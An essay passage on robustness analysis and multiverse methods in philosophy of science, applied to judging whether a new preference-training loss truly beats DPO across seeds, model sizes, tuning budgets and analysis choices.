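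A study can also change too much at once. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account of Brown's experiments but argues that it fails for many simulation models. Harris also discusses Ryan O'Loughlin's objection that climate models differ in so many ways that comparing them isolates no single rival. Similarly, if an alignment team changes the library, base model, training data and judge together and the new loss no longer leads, any of the four changes could be the reason. A lead that survives all four is easier to interpret, because it counts against every rival that predicted its disappearance, unless the new setup happens to favour the new loss in a way the old one didn't.

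### Rivals nobody has thought of

Researchers can test only the rivals they have thought of. Perrin wrote of Gouy's work that "no other cause of the movement could be imagined", which is weaker than saying there was no other cause. Schupbach's catch-all hypothesis covers the explanations nobody has thought of. Suppose the claim and the known rival each have a probability of 0.4, and the catch-all has 0.2. If a result eliminates the known rival, and the claim and the catch-all predicted that result equally well, the claim rises to 0.67 and the catch-all to 0.33. Further tests can raise that two-to-one ratio only if the claim predicts their results better than the catch-all does.

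The best reply is to derive from the claim a prediction so specific that an unknown cause would be unlikely to produce the same result. Perrin did this with tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow pigment, suspended in water. He reasoned that if the grains move because molecules strike them, their concentration should fall by the same fraction with each equal rise in height, as the concentration of air does. He counted 13,000 grains at four levels 30 micrometres apart and found concentrations in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. A constant fraction would have given 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

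He could also use the rate of thinning to calculate the number of molecules in a mole, the chemist's standard quantity of a substance. He obtained $7.05\times10^{23}$, and physicists had already estimated about $6.2\times10^{23}$ by a quite different method, from the viscosity of gases. An unknown cause might easily make grains jiggle, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it also produced that number.

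Claims about alignment methods seldom yield such precise predictions, but some yield more than "the new loss will win again". Suppose the new loss differs from DPO only by capping how far training can push the chosen and rejected answers apart. If the cap explains the lead, the lead should vanish when the experimenter sets the cap too high for training to reach, and grow when training runs longer. If this pattern has a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0.2 under the catch-all, finding it raises the claim's probability from 0.67 to 0.9. The 0.2 is a guess, since nobody can calculate what an unspecified explanation predicts. Even so, a faulty default value in the code is much less likely to produce the whole pattern than to produce one more win.

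### Rivals that act together

The new loss might be slightly better than DPO and also have had more tuning, so ruling out the tuning explanation removes one of the ways the claim could be true. It therefore isn't obvious that doing so makes the claim more probable. Schupbach answers with the other form of the competition condition, in which a rival can be true alongside the claim but takes away its support. Suppose the claim had a probability of 0.3 before any experiment. The probability stays at 0.3 if tuning accounts for the lead, because the lead is then no evidence for the claim, and rises to, say, 0.8 if tuning doesn't. A reader who thinks the two cases equally likely should give the claim the average, 0.55. A test that rules out the tuning explanation raises that to about 0.8, or higher if the new result also supports the claim directly.

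Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, is less optimistic and argues that agreement reliably indicates confirmation only when the hypotheses exclude one another. Researchers can often meet that condition by attaching numbers to the claim. Since "the loss is better" and "tuning helped" can both be true, they could instead compare "the loss accounts for at least 4 of the 6 points" with "the loss accounts for less than 4", only one of which can be true.

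Reporting the size of the lead also helps when two rival explanations jointly produce it. Suppose that unequal tuning contributes 3 points of a 6-point lead, longer answers contribute the other 3, and the loss itself contributes nothing. An experimenter who equalises only the tuning still finds a 3-point lead, and so does one who compares answers of equal length but leaves the tuning unequal. Each might report that the result survived a discriminating test, and together they would seem to have ruled out both rivals. Controlling both factors in the same experiment would reduce the lead to zero. Tests of separate rivals should therefore keep the earlier controls in place and report how far the lead shrank as well as which method won.

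### Tests that discriminate only weakly

Few experiments on language models make a rival's prediction almost impossible, as the moving stone did for the vital force. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, sets out an older account by the philosopher Paul Horwich that asks for less. Let $H_1$ be the claim and $H_2, H_3, \ldots$ its rivals, and compare a more diverse body of evidence $D$ with a narrower one $F$, both of which the claim implies. Then

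$$\frac{\Pr(H_1\mid D)}{\Pr(H_1\mid F)}=\frac{\sum_i \Pr(H_i)\Pr(F\mid H_i)}{\sum_i \Pr(H_i)\Pr(D\mid H_i)}.$$

Horwich's formula shows that elimination can be a matter of degree. The diverse evidence supports the claim more strongly if the plausible rivals make $D$ less probable than $F$, even if they don't make $D$ very improbable. Horwich assumed that the list of rivals is complete and that only one hypothesis on it can be true, so Schupbach added a catch-all hypothesis and a second kind of competition.

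Experimenters can often strengthen a weak test, for example by averaging more runs. Suppose the claim is that the new loss has a true lead of 2 points, and the rival explanation is that it had lucky seeds and the true difference is zero. Scores are normally distributed, and their standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, which is what Li estimated for DPO on one small model. The test succeeds if the new loss leads by at least 1 point. With one run of each method, the probability of success is 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.36 if the rival is true, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Averaging eight runs of each method changes the probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16, and the ratio to about 5.3.

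Several weak tests can together support a claim as strongly as one strong test. Four results with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 multiply the odds on the claim by about 5, slightly more than the 4.5 from the single test that gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results satisfy Fitelson's two equations for independent evidence, and four weak tests that all rely on the same faulty judge don't.

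## The view that agreement among simplified tests proves little

Brown watched real particles, so his experiments showed directly whether powdered stone moves in water. Levins compared sets of equations, which can only represent a population. Much alignment research lies between the two, because researchers run real experiments on small language models but often hope to learn about larger ones that cost too much to train repeatedly. Sceptics argue that when tests stand in for something else, their agreement is evidence about the stand-ins and little more.

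### The case against agreement among false models

Orzack and Sober distinguished three situations: modellers may know that one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know whether any is true. If one model is true, whatever they all imply is also true, but modellers rarely know that one is. In the other two situations, agreement may reflect only what the models have in common. For example, chance affects who survives in any finite population, so all models in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population imply that the population is infinite. Adding more such models doesn't make an infinite population more likely.

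Orzack and Sober also doubted that data could help. Data may fit two competing models that share a result, but if we would have kept believing the result even if the data had fitted neither model, the data didn't test it. According to Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Orzack, Sober and Brian McLoone more recently objected that what a set of assumptions implies is a matter of logic, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen replies that real modellers don't know in advance everything their assumptions imply, and can reasonably change their minds when they find out.

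Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, concluded that robustness analysis is "best regarded as a method of discovery rather than confirmation". It can suggest which causes to investigate, but confirming them takes evidence from elsewhere. Odenbaugh (2013), in *Robustness Redux*, presents the problem as a dilemma. Suppose a modeller replaces an unrealistic assumption and still derives the result. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could have relied on it alone. If it is also unrealistic, the result still depends on a false assumption.

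### The Volterra principle

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, replies that finding a shared result is only the first step. The modeller should then identify the structure that produces it in every model, and ask whether the real system has that structure. His main example is a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately. If $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, then

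$$\frac{dV}{dt}=rV-aVP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=baVP-mP.$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ is the rate at which predators catch prey, and $b$ is the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Setting both equations to zero gives their averages over time:

$$\hat V=\frac{m}{ab},\qquad \hat P=\frac{r}{a}.$$

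The average number of prey depends on how fast predators die ($m$), and the average number of predators depends on how fast prey multiply ($r$). A pesticide that kills both lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so it leaves more prey and fewer predators on average. With $r=1$, $m=0.5$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.5$, prey and predators both average 10 units. If the pesticide lowers $r$ to 0.8 and raises $m$ to 0.7, prey average 14 units and predators average 8. Ecologists call this effect the Volterra principle.

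Weisberg then checks which features of the model remain when its assumptions change. If the prey population can't exceed $K$, the first term becomes $r(1-V/K)V$ and the endless cycles disappear. The average number of prey is still $m/ab$, but the average number of predators becomes $(r/a)(1-m/abK)$. With $K=100$, the same pesticide raises the prey average from 10 to 14 and lowers the predator average from 9 to about 6.9. The principle also holds in a third model, in which there is a limit to how much each predator can eat. *The Robust Volterra Principle*, by Weisberg and Reisman, extends the analysis to simulations that follow individual animals.

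Weisberg draws a conditional claim from such models and calls it a robust theorem. The claim is that, other things being equal, if the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey, then a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. To apply this to sharks and cod, a biologist still has to find out whether they are related in that way and whether some other cause interferes. Field observation is the most reliable way to do both.

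Weisberg therefore agrees with Orzack and Sober that comparing models doesn't confirm anything by itself. Our confidence in the conditional claim comes from long experience of successfully describing populations with equations like these, which he calls low-level confirmation. But he also suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain a structure, the real system very probably has it too. This is much less convincing, since modellers who already believed the system had that structure may have put it into every model.

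### Which models were in the set

Houkes and Vaesen make this point in *Robust!*, writing that "Robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints." Their example uses similar equations. Two economists, Saviotti and Mani, applied the equations for competing species to competing technologies. In their simulations, when competition was intense, technologies disappeared at least as fast as new ones arrived, across a range of growth rates. But other models of how technologies spread, some of which forecast sales well, are based on consumers imitating one another or old equipment wearing out. If imitation matters more than competition, the agreement among Saviotti and Mani's simulations is weak evidence about, say, mobile phones.

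A modeller could try every kind of model that comes to mind instead of choosing a family of models in advance. Houkes and Vaesen answer that a shared result could still be an accident of which models the modeller tried. To rule that out, the modeller would have to examine every conceivable model.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend a more modest use of the method. They discuss Paul Krugman's model, in which industry gathers in one region when large factories are much cheaper to run per item, firms have a lot of market power, and transport is cheap. To keep the mathematics simple, Krugman assumed that a fixed fraction of all goods melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists derived the same main result using a linear transport cost and a different formula for consumers' preferences, so the result probably doesn't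 depend on the melting assumption. Neither account of transport is accurate, but both include the realistic assumption that moving goods is costly.

This is a good answer to Odenbaugh's dilemma, because a replacement assumption can be informative without being true, as long as it is false in a different way. It also weakens Orzack and Sober's argument, because a model that is false as a whole can contain true parts. The infinite population in models of natural selection is a mathematical convenience, whereas the gathering of industry is an effect that the causes in Krugman's model could really have.

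Odenbaugh and Alexandrova also demand that modellers replace every false assumption before claiming to have found a cause. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) reply in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* that no model could meet this demand. By that standard, a model with a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant wouldn't represent gravity at all.

They concede, however, that robustness analysis doesn't replace testing against data, and that it helps only if the core assumptions are reasonably realistic. They also accept that changing one assumption isn't enough when others known to be false remain. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's example was a model of how forests change. Horn had checked the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one but had left other false assumptions unchanged. Lehtinen adds that the support a result gains from robustness "may never be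 very strong".

Even with this defence, agreement among models can't show that their shared core is true of the target system or make up for a poor choice of models.

### Harris on adequacy

Harris explains why an inference from models to the world needs a premise of its own. In Brown's case, the hypothesis under test, that the fluid is in constant internal movement, could itself explain the motion he saw. But suppose several epidemic models predict that a treatment programme will eradicate a disease. Eradication in the real population can't explain why a computer program predicts it. Harris compares this to reading a person's weight from a set of scales, where the number depends both on the weight and on whether the scales work.

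So the hypothesis that could explain the agreement has two parts:

$H$: the result holds in the target system, *and* the models are adequate, not by mere luck, for finding out whether it does.

To see why she excludes luck, suppose a model assumes that the liver breaks down a drug, when the kidneys do, and still predicts the right concentration in the blood. If we have no reason to think that the choice of organ is irrelevant, the success looks like a coincidence. Nothing then connects the two parts of $H$, so evidence for one doesn't support the other.

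Harris next considers models that make incompatible assumptions about the target. Her example, which she takes from Winsberg, is a pair of climate simulations that represent cloud formation differently. Both put the climate's eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide above 2 °C. She argues that Schupbach's account can't show why their agreement matters, whatever the researcher believes about clouds:

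- If the researcher thinks that the difference in clouds matters, at most one simulation can be adequate except by luck. $H$ then has a probability of zero.
- If the researcher thinks that it doesn't matter, both simulations may be adequate, but they had to give the same answer. No rival explanation predicts that the second would disagree, so the second can't rule one out.
- If the researcher doesn't know whether it matters, one of the first two cases must hold, and Schupbach's conditions fail in both.

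She illustrates the argument with a detective who questions people in two rooms. In room A, at most one person saw the murder, so two people who name the same suspect can't both have seen it. In room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so a second answer adds nothing to the first. A detective who doesn't know which room the people are in faces one of these problems but can't tell which.

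The argument fails in the third case. A researcher who is unsure whether clouds matter can take both $H$ and a rival seriously, although $H$ requires that clouds don't matter and the rival requires that they do. Suppose that after the first simulation the researcher thinks four possibilities equally likely:

| Possibility | Second simulation | Probability before | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
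| Clouds don't matter, and both simulations are adequate ($H$) | Agrees | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Clouds don't matter, and both simulations are wrong in the same way | Agrees | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Clouds matter, and produced the first result (the rival) | Disagrees | 0.25 | 0 |
| Clouds matter, but the second simulation happens to agree | Agrees | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Agreement rules out the rival and makes $H$ more probable, as Schupbach's account requires. But it also raises the probability that both simulations are wrong in the same way by exactly as much. Further simulations that share the error can't distinguish these two possibilities, so Harris's premise about adequacy matters even if her argument against Schupbach fails.

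Harris does not conclude that agreement is worthless. If the detective knows that exactly one person in room A saw the murder, and has no reason to suspect collusion, each person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness has named him. Agreement among models might similarly make it more likely that at least one adequate model supports the result. Harris says researchers would then need some idea of what an adequate model could look like and how well their set of models covers the possibilities.

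### Experiments and stand-ins

Suppose a team trains one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and another with the new preference loss from the earlier example, and a judge prefers the second copy's answers. This is a direct experiment on those two models, and the hypothesis under test can explain the judge's preference, as it could explain the result in Brown's case. Orzack and Sober's complaint about evidence without observation doesn't apply, because the team observed the result and could have observed the opposite. Lehtinen likewise distinguishes experiments, whose results are themselves evidence, from derivations, which need a separate connection to evidence.

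If the team wants to know which loss to use on a 400-billion-parameter model, the same comparison becomes part of a model-based argument, with the small models standing in for the large one. The claim then has Harris's two parts, that the new loss is better for the large model and that the small models are adequate for finding that out. More seeds, equal tuning and other 7-billion-parameter models can all strengthen the finding about small models, but they can't show whether the ranking depends on size, because the models tested are all the same size.

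Let $p$ be the probability that the finding about small models is correct, and $\alpha$ the probability that small models are adequate for this question. Suppose that an adequate stand-in always has the same winner as the target, that an inadequate one is no better than a coin toss, and that the two probabilities are independent. The probability that the new loss is better for the large model is then

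$$\alpha p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $p=0.9$, this is 0.74. Raising $p$ to 0.99 with more small experiments increases it only to 0.79, and it can't exceed 0.8 however many of them agree. Evidence that raises $\alpha$ to 0.9, with $p$ still at 0.9, increases it to 0.86.

Small language models have an advantage over Levins's equations as stand-ins because they usually have much the same architecture as the large model, and the team can train them with the same loss on the same preference data. *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* (Kuorikoski and Lehtinen, 2009) defends robustness analysis by treating modelling as drawing conclusions from assumptions, and it criticises taking the idea of models as surrogate systems too literally. But a small language model that stands in for a large one really is a surrogate system, which is a disadvantage because nobody can list a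 trained network's assumptions the way Krugman could list his and say which he thought realistic. Researchers instead have to work out which of the network's features the target would need to share.

Suppose the new loss wins on two small models, one that saw many examples of instructions and answers during pretraining and one that saw almost none. At least one of them differs from the target model in this respect, so their agreement is some evidence that such examples don't affect the ranking. But because both models are small, results from both could be misleading about the large one for the same reason, and their agreement isn't evidence that size doesn't matter. The target may also differ in ways other than size. For example, a deployed model may go through further rounds of training that could erase or reverse a lead measured after the first.

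### Evidence that a stand-in is adequate

Independent evidence that a small model is an adequate stand-in for a large one has to include some observation of the large model, or of systems known to resemble it in the relevant respects. A track record is one kind of such evidence. Researchers could take pairs of methods that have been compared on both small and large models and count how often the same method won on both. Suppose an adequate stand-in picks the right winner nine times in ten and an inadequate one five times in ten. If the winners match in eight pairs out of ten, the odds that the stand-in is adequate rise by a factor of about 4.4, which raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.82.

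The earlier pairs of methods should resemble the new one, because a stand-in that ranks reinforcement learning algorithms correctly may still rank preference losses badly. The record should also include some surprises, such as an older method winning. If the newer method won at both sizes in every pair, always choosing the newer method would have worked just as well without any small experiments.

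Weisberg's approach implies that a team should check whether the large model has the structure that produced the result in the small ones. Suppose the small experiments support the claim that the new loss does better if DPO pushes the chosen and rejected answers further apart than the new loss's cap allows. The team can train the large model once with DPO and record the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. If the gap never reaches the cap, the cap would have no effect, and the team shouldn't expect the new loss to do better in the large model. If the gap goes well beyond the cap, the condition is met, but the team must still check for anything else that could cancel the advantage, such as a later stage of training.

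Lehtinen describes a less direct kind of support. Climate models reproduce past warming, and this success can support their forecasts, provided both results depend on the same well-supported assumptions. The success would not support a forecast that depended on a false assumption that played no part in reproducing past warming.

An alignment team could reason the same way about the explanation that DPO pushes answers too far apart. That explanation might also imply that even the chosen answers become less probable late in training. Finding this in the large model would support the explanation there, along with its prediction that the new loss will do better. But the finding wouldn't support the prediction if the drop had an unrelated cause, such as a learning rate that is too high. The team could check by lowering the learning rate in the large run and seeing whether the effect remains.

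## The view that rankings hold only under stated conditions

Weisberg's claim about pesticides applied only to predators and prey that regulate each other's numbers. On the fourth view, claims about alignment methods should usually be conditional too. There may be no best method in general, so researchers should report which method wins under which conditions. In the invented scores for methods A, B and C, for example, B beats A when the model is large and each method gets 40 trials, and A beats B otherwise. This description is correct for all six settings, whereas A's higher average doesn't show that B wins in two of them.

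### Multiverse analysis

A *multiverse analysis* is one way to draw such a map. The researcher lists every defensible option for each choice in a study, runs all the combinations and reports how the conclusion depends on them. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, using a psychology study by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius as its example. Durante's team had reported that single women were less religious when they were fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. In their first sample, of 275 women, the result had a p-value of 0.012, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would be unlikely if there were no real effect.

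Steegen and colleagues identified five arbitrary choices in how Durante and her collaborators had prepared their data. The team's papers had used five different definitions of the fertile days. Women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner" could count as single, as in a relationship, or as neither. The other choices were how to predict a woman's next period and which women to exclude. This gave $5\times2\times3\times3\times2=180$ combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120, about 6 per cent, produced a p-value below 0.05, which is close to what we should expect if there were no effect.

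An alignment team could compare DPO with a new loss in the same way. Four learning rates, four values of $\beta$ and three base models make 48 settings, and a second judging model doubles the comparisons to 96. The team would have to train two models in each of the 48 settings, whereas the psychologists only had to repeat a calculation on data they already had.

### Two case studies from machine learning

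Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, brought the method to machine learning and found a way to reduce the computation it requires. They run a sample of settings and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the results of untried settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. They then run the settings that should reduce the total uncertainty most, and repeat.

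Ordinary tuning concentrates on whichever settings look best, which can be misleading. Bell and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier with two adjustable values. A search for the highest accuracy suggested a single good region, but an exploratory search with the same number of trials found a long plateau, where one value could vary freely as long as the other changed with it.

Their first case study was about optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights. At each step, an optimiser subtracts $\alpha d_t$ from the weights, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and Adam calculate $d_t$ differently:

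$$d_t^{\text{SGD}}=\mu d_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad d_t^{\text{Adam}}=\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the current gradient and $\mu$ sets how quickly the influence of older gradients fades. Adam divides a running average of the gradients, $\hat m_t$, by an estimate of their recent size, $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the division numerically stable. Wilson and colleagues reported that SGD with momentum beat Adam on several tasks, but two later teams found that tuning $\epsilon$ removed SGD's advantage on one of those tasks.

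Bell and colleagues compared two optimisers, SGD and Adam, by training VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images. They varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 1 and $\epsilon$ from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$, in three batches of 32 settings. SGD did better over a broad middle range of learning rates. Adam did better below about 0.001 and, less certainly, at the highest rates. The learning rate accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the performance gap between the optimisers, and $\epsilon$ for almost none.

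Each of these comparisons used the same learning rate for both optimisers. But Adam's division changes the size of its steps, so a rate that suits SGD may not suit Adam. The map therefore shows the effect of changing the optimiser without changing the learning rate. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser may make little difference for people who tune the learning rate.

The second case study examined batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update. Several teams had reported a "generalization gap", in which networks trained with larger batches did worse on new data. Others had found that raising the learning rate along with the batch size prevented this. Bell and colleagues tested ten batch sizes from 16 to 8,192 with various learning rates, three network designs and three sets of images. They analysed the 100 of 224 runs that reached 99 per cent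 accuracy on the training data.

In the raw results, larger batches went with slightly lower test accuracy (a correlation of −0.2). But accuracy held steady in all three designs, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, when the learning rate rose with the batch size. On the third set of images, no network got more than 1 per cent of the test images right.

The statistical evidence that batch size and learning rate interact is modest. The data were only about 1.7 times as probable under a model with an interaction as under one without, or 2.9 times if we leave out the third set of images. The appearance of the same plateau for all three designs is more persuasive. The finding that accuracy holds if the learning rate rises with the batch size is also more general than the claim it replaces, that larger batches do worse. It was correct for six combinations of network and data, while the truth of the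 earlier claim depends on what happens to the learning rate.

### Five ways for a conclusion to fail

AI agents have made multiverse analysis much cheaper. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents reanalyse the data behind ten published studies from a management journal. One agent listed the possible choices, and another decided which were valid before any agent calculated a result. A third ran the valid combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The agents reproduced all the original estimates and calculated 1,755 alternatives, at a median cost of $56 per paper. For two of the papers, no valid combination gave a statistically significant result in the published direction.

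Gao and Xiao distinguish five ways for a conclusion to fail, and each has a counterpart in alignment research.

| What fails | Example from the ten studies | Counterpart for a new loss reported to beat DPO by 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78 per cent of combinations gave an effect in the opposite direction | The new loss wins in the published setting but loses in most others |
| Magnitude | All 216 combinations gave the published direction, but the typical effect was half as large | The new loss wins in every setting, but usually by about 3 points |
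| Significance | 95 per cent of combinations gave the published direction, but only 3 per cent were significant | The new loss usually leads, but by no more than scores vary between seeds |
| Identification (whether the claimed cause produced the effect) | 91 of 192 combinations were significant, but 90 of those also showed an "effect" before the treatment | The model trained with the new loss was already ahead before that training began |
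| Estimand (the quantity a study is meant to estimate) | The conclusion held in 75 of 96 combinations for one outcome and 7 of 96 for another | A judge prefers the new model's answers, but the model is no better at refusing harmful requests |

Of the five kinds of failure, only a failure of sign is a rank reversal, so a reader who checks only whether the same method keeps winning will miss the other four. The percentage of significant results can also mislead. In the study that failed on identification, 47 per cent of combinations gave significant results, a higher share than in most of the ten studies, but almost all of those combinations failed the check for an effect before treatment.

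Alignment researchers can check identification more easily than researchers who study existing data, because they decide which model gets which loss. They can score both models before preference training starts. They can also run their whole procedure with DPO as both the new method and the baseline, giving one copy forty tuning trials and the other four. Both copies use the same loss, so if the first reliably scores higher, the extra tuning is responsible.

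### Whether conditional claims help with new cases

The main objection to this view is that a claim tied to every condition is no help in a new case. "The new loss beat DPO on this 7-billion-parameter model, with this data, library and judge" may be true, but a team with next year's model needs to know which of those conditions matter.

Some of the apparent conditions may also be due to noise. Suppose two methods are equally good and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, as Li estimated in one setting. With one run of each method per setting, one or the other will lead by at least 2 points in about half of all settings. A researcher could easily invent a condition to explain each of those leads.

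A conditional claim can still generalise if we know why the condition matters, because we can then look for the same cause in the new case. For example, studies regularly find that online training beats offline training, which is puzzling because a reward model that learns from a set of preferences can't add information to them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two approaches reach the same solution under idealised assumptions.

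They then compared offline DPO with an online version on a summarising task. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a new training pair. Both versions used the same human preferences and hyperparameters. The online version's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher as they varied the amount of preference data.

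Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple standard from limited data, and online training then has to search only among models that do well by such standards. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which are much easier to write. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1 point.
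- They scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a summary that a person had written. A judge would have to know that text, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. That doesn't explain the second result, because more offline training still raised the score slightly. The claim that online training helps when judging is easier than writing therefore has some experimental support, but it also covers tasks that nobody has tried. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger advantage for online training on tasks that need long-range planning, though they only tested summarising.

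*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives mathematically how RLHF and DPO rank under different conditions. The ranking assumes unlimited data and depends on whether the reward model and the policy are each flexible enough to represent what they need to learn.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
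| **Language model can represent the ideal behaviour** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Language model cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

If only the language model is limited, RLHF still learns the true reward and finds the best behaviour the language model can produce, while DPO fits people's choices directly and may produce worse behaviour. If only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises for the wrong reward. DPO avoids this because it has no separate reward model. In experiments on a 774-million-parameter model, Shi and colleagues limited a network by freezing some of its layers, and the predicted methods performed better.

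With limited data, RLHF can have a further advantage. In a simple task that Shi and colleagues constructed, the reward depends mainly on $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the error in the learned reward is on the order of $k\log d/n$ for RLHF and $d/n$ for DPO. If $d=1000$ and $k=50$, RLHF's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constant factors.

The map may explain some conflicting results. Shi and colleagues note that Rafailov's team found DPO ahead of PPO when the reward model was fairly weak, while Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF could beat DPO with a good one. This is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues classified these studies after the winners were known. Correctly predicting the winner of a new comparison would be better evidence. Also, nobody can directly check whether a network could represent the "true reward" behind people's choices, so a team would have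 to use a substitute, such as the reward model's accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen.

### Who decides which choices are defensible

Steegen and colleagues took many of their alternatives from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman consider this sensible for criticising one study, because it shows what its researchers might have done. It works less well for settling a question, since each researcher may end up with a different multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that analysed the same three datasets on teenagers' well-being and digital technology use. One concluded that any association was small, and the other found a substantial negative association for girls who used social media.

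Including every possible analysis doesn't solve the problem. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a multiverse of 3.6 billion combinations. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg criticised it because most of the combinations were inferior. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she found that much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once the question was made precise. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses that fit causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend. Applying this rule to three well-known multiverses reversed one conclusion that the results were fragile, left another unchanged, and traced the instability in the third to analyses that the assumptions didn't justify.

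Using AI agents still requires judgement. When Gao and Xiao repeated their whole procedure with another company's model, the two models gave the same validity judgement on 221 of 334 matching options and the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, the second model's options left out a control that the first had used in every combination. With the second model, 46 per cent of combinations supported the published conclusion, compared with 10 per cent with the first.

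Bell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to choose which settings to test, but argue that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a single point, and that other researchers can see the range and extend it. In alignment research, the advocates of each method could propose its range before anyone sees the results, and researchers could apply the same rule for excluding failed runs to both methods.

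The percentage of settings in which a method wins depends heavily on which settings count. Suppose a new loss beats DPO in 12 of 20 settings, but in 8 of those the learning rate is so high that DPO's model produces gibberish. The new loss wins in 60 per cent of all the settings, but in only 4 of the 12 that remain once those 8 are excluded. Either way, the new loss wins at very high learning rates and DPO usually wins at lower ones. A team that can check its models and retrain them can ignore the settings in which DPO collapses, but a team that can train only once may not want to risk a collapse.

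## Whether the ranking survives a change of budget

Teams differ in how many hyperparameter settings they can try and how long they can train each model, and a change in either can reverse a ranking.

### The expected best score

Papers usually report the best score that the researchers found, which tends to be higher the more settings they tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how high a score a team should expect for each number of trials. Suppose the team picks settings at random from a fixed range, and let $P(V\le v)$ be the probability that one trial scores $v$ or less. All $n$ trials score $v$ or less with probability $P(V\le v)^n$, so the expected best score is

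$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\,\big(P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n\big).$$

Suppose method X scores between 0.40 and 0.60 and method Y scores between 0.20 and 0.70, with every score in each range equally likely. For a method whose scores range from $a$ to $b$, the expected best of $n$ trials is $a+(b-a)\,n/(n+1)$.

| Trials for each method | X's expected best | Y's expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
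| 2 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.582 | 0.655 |
| 40 | 0.595 | 0.688 |

On average, X leads after one trial because its typical score is higher. The methods tie at two trials, and Y leads from three onwards because its best settings score higher. In a single search with three trials each, X would still beat Y about 36 per cent of the time.

The formula also shows how large a lead unequal tuning can produce. In the earlier invented example, the developers ran forty trials for their new loss and four for DPO. If both methods had Y's wide range of scores, the new loss would lead DPO by 0.688 to 0.600 on average, although neither is better. With X's narrower range, the lead would be only 0.595 to 0.560.

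Some rankings can't reverse as both methods get more trials. If method A is at least as likely as method B to exceed any given score, A's expected best score is at least as high as B's whenever both get the same number of trials. X and Y don't meet this condition, because X is more likely to exceed 0.45 but only Y can exceed 0.60. A team can look for such a pattern in the scores from its own search.

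Dodge and colleagues found real comparisons in which the ranking reversed as the budget changed. They ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a convolutional neural network on sorting sentences into five sentiment classes. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about ten trials, but the network overtook it with more.

On a similar task, they measured the budget in training time and compared three ways of representing words. Simple word vectors did best with less than two hours of training. Adding representations from a pretrained language model, without training that model further, did best with between about six hours and a day. With ten days, training the language model further did best. An earlier team had recommended leaving the language model unchanged, which was good advice only for the middle budgets.

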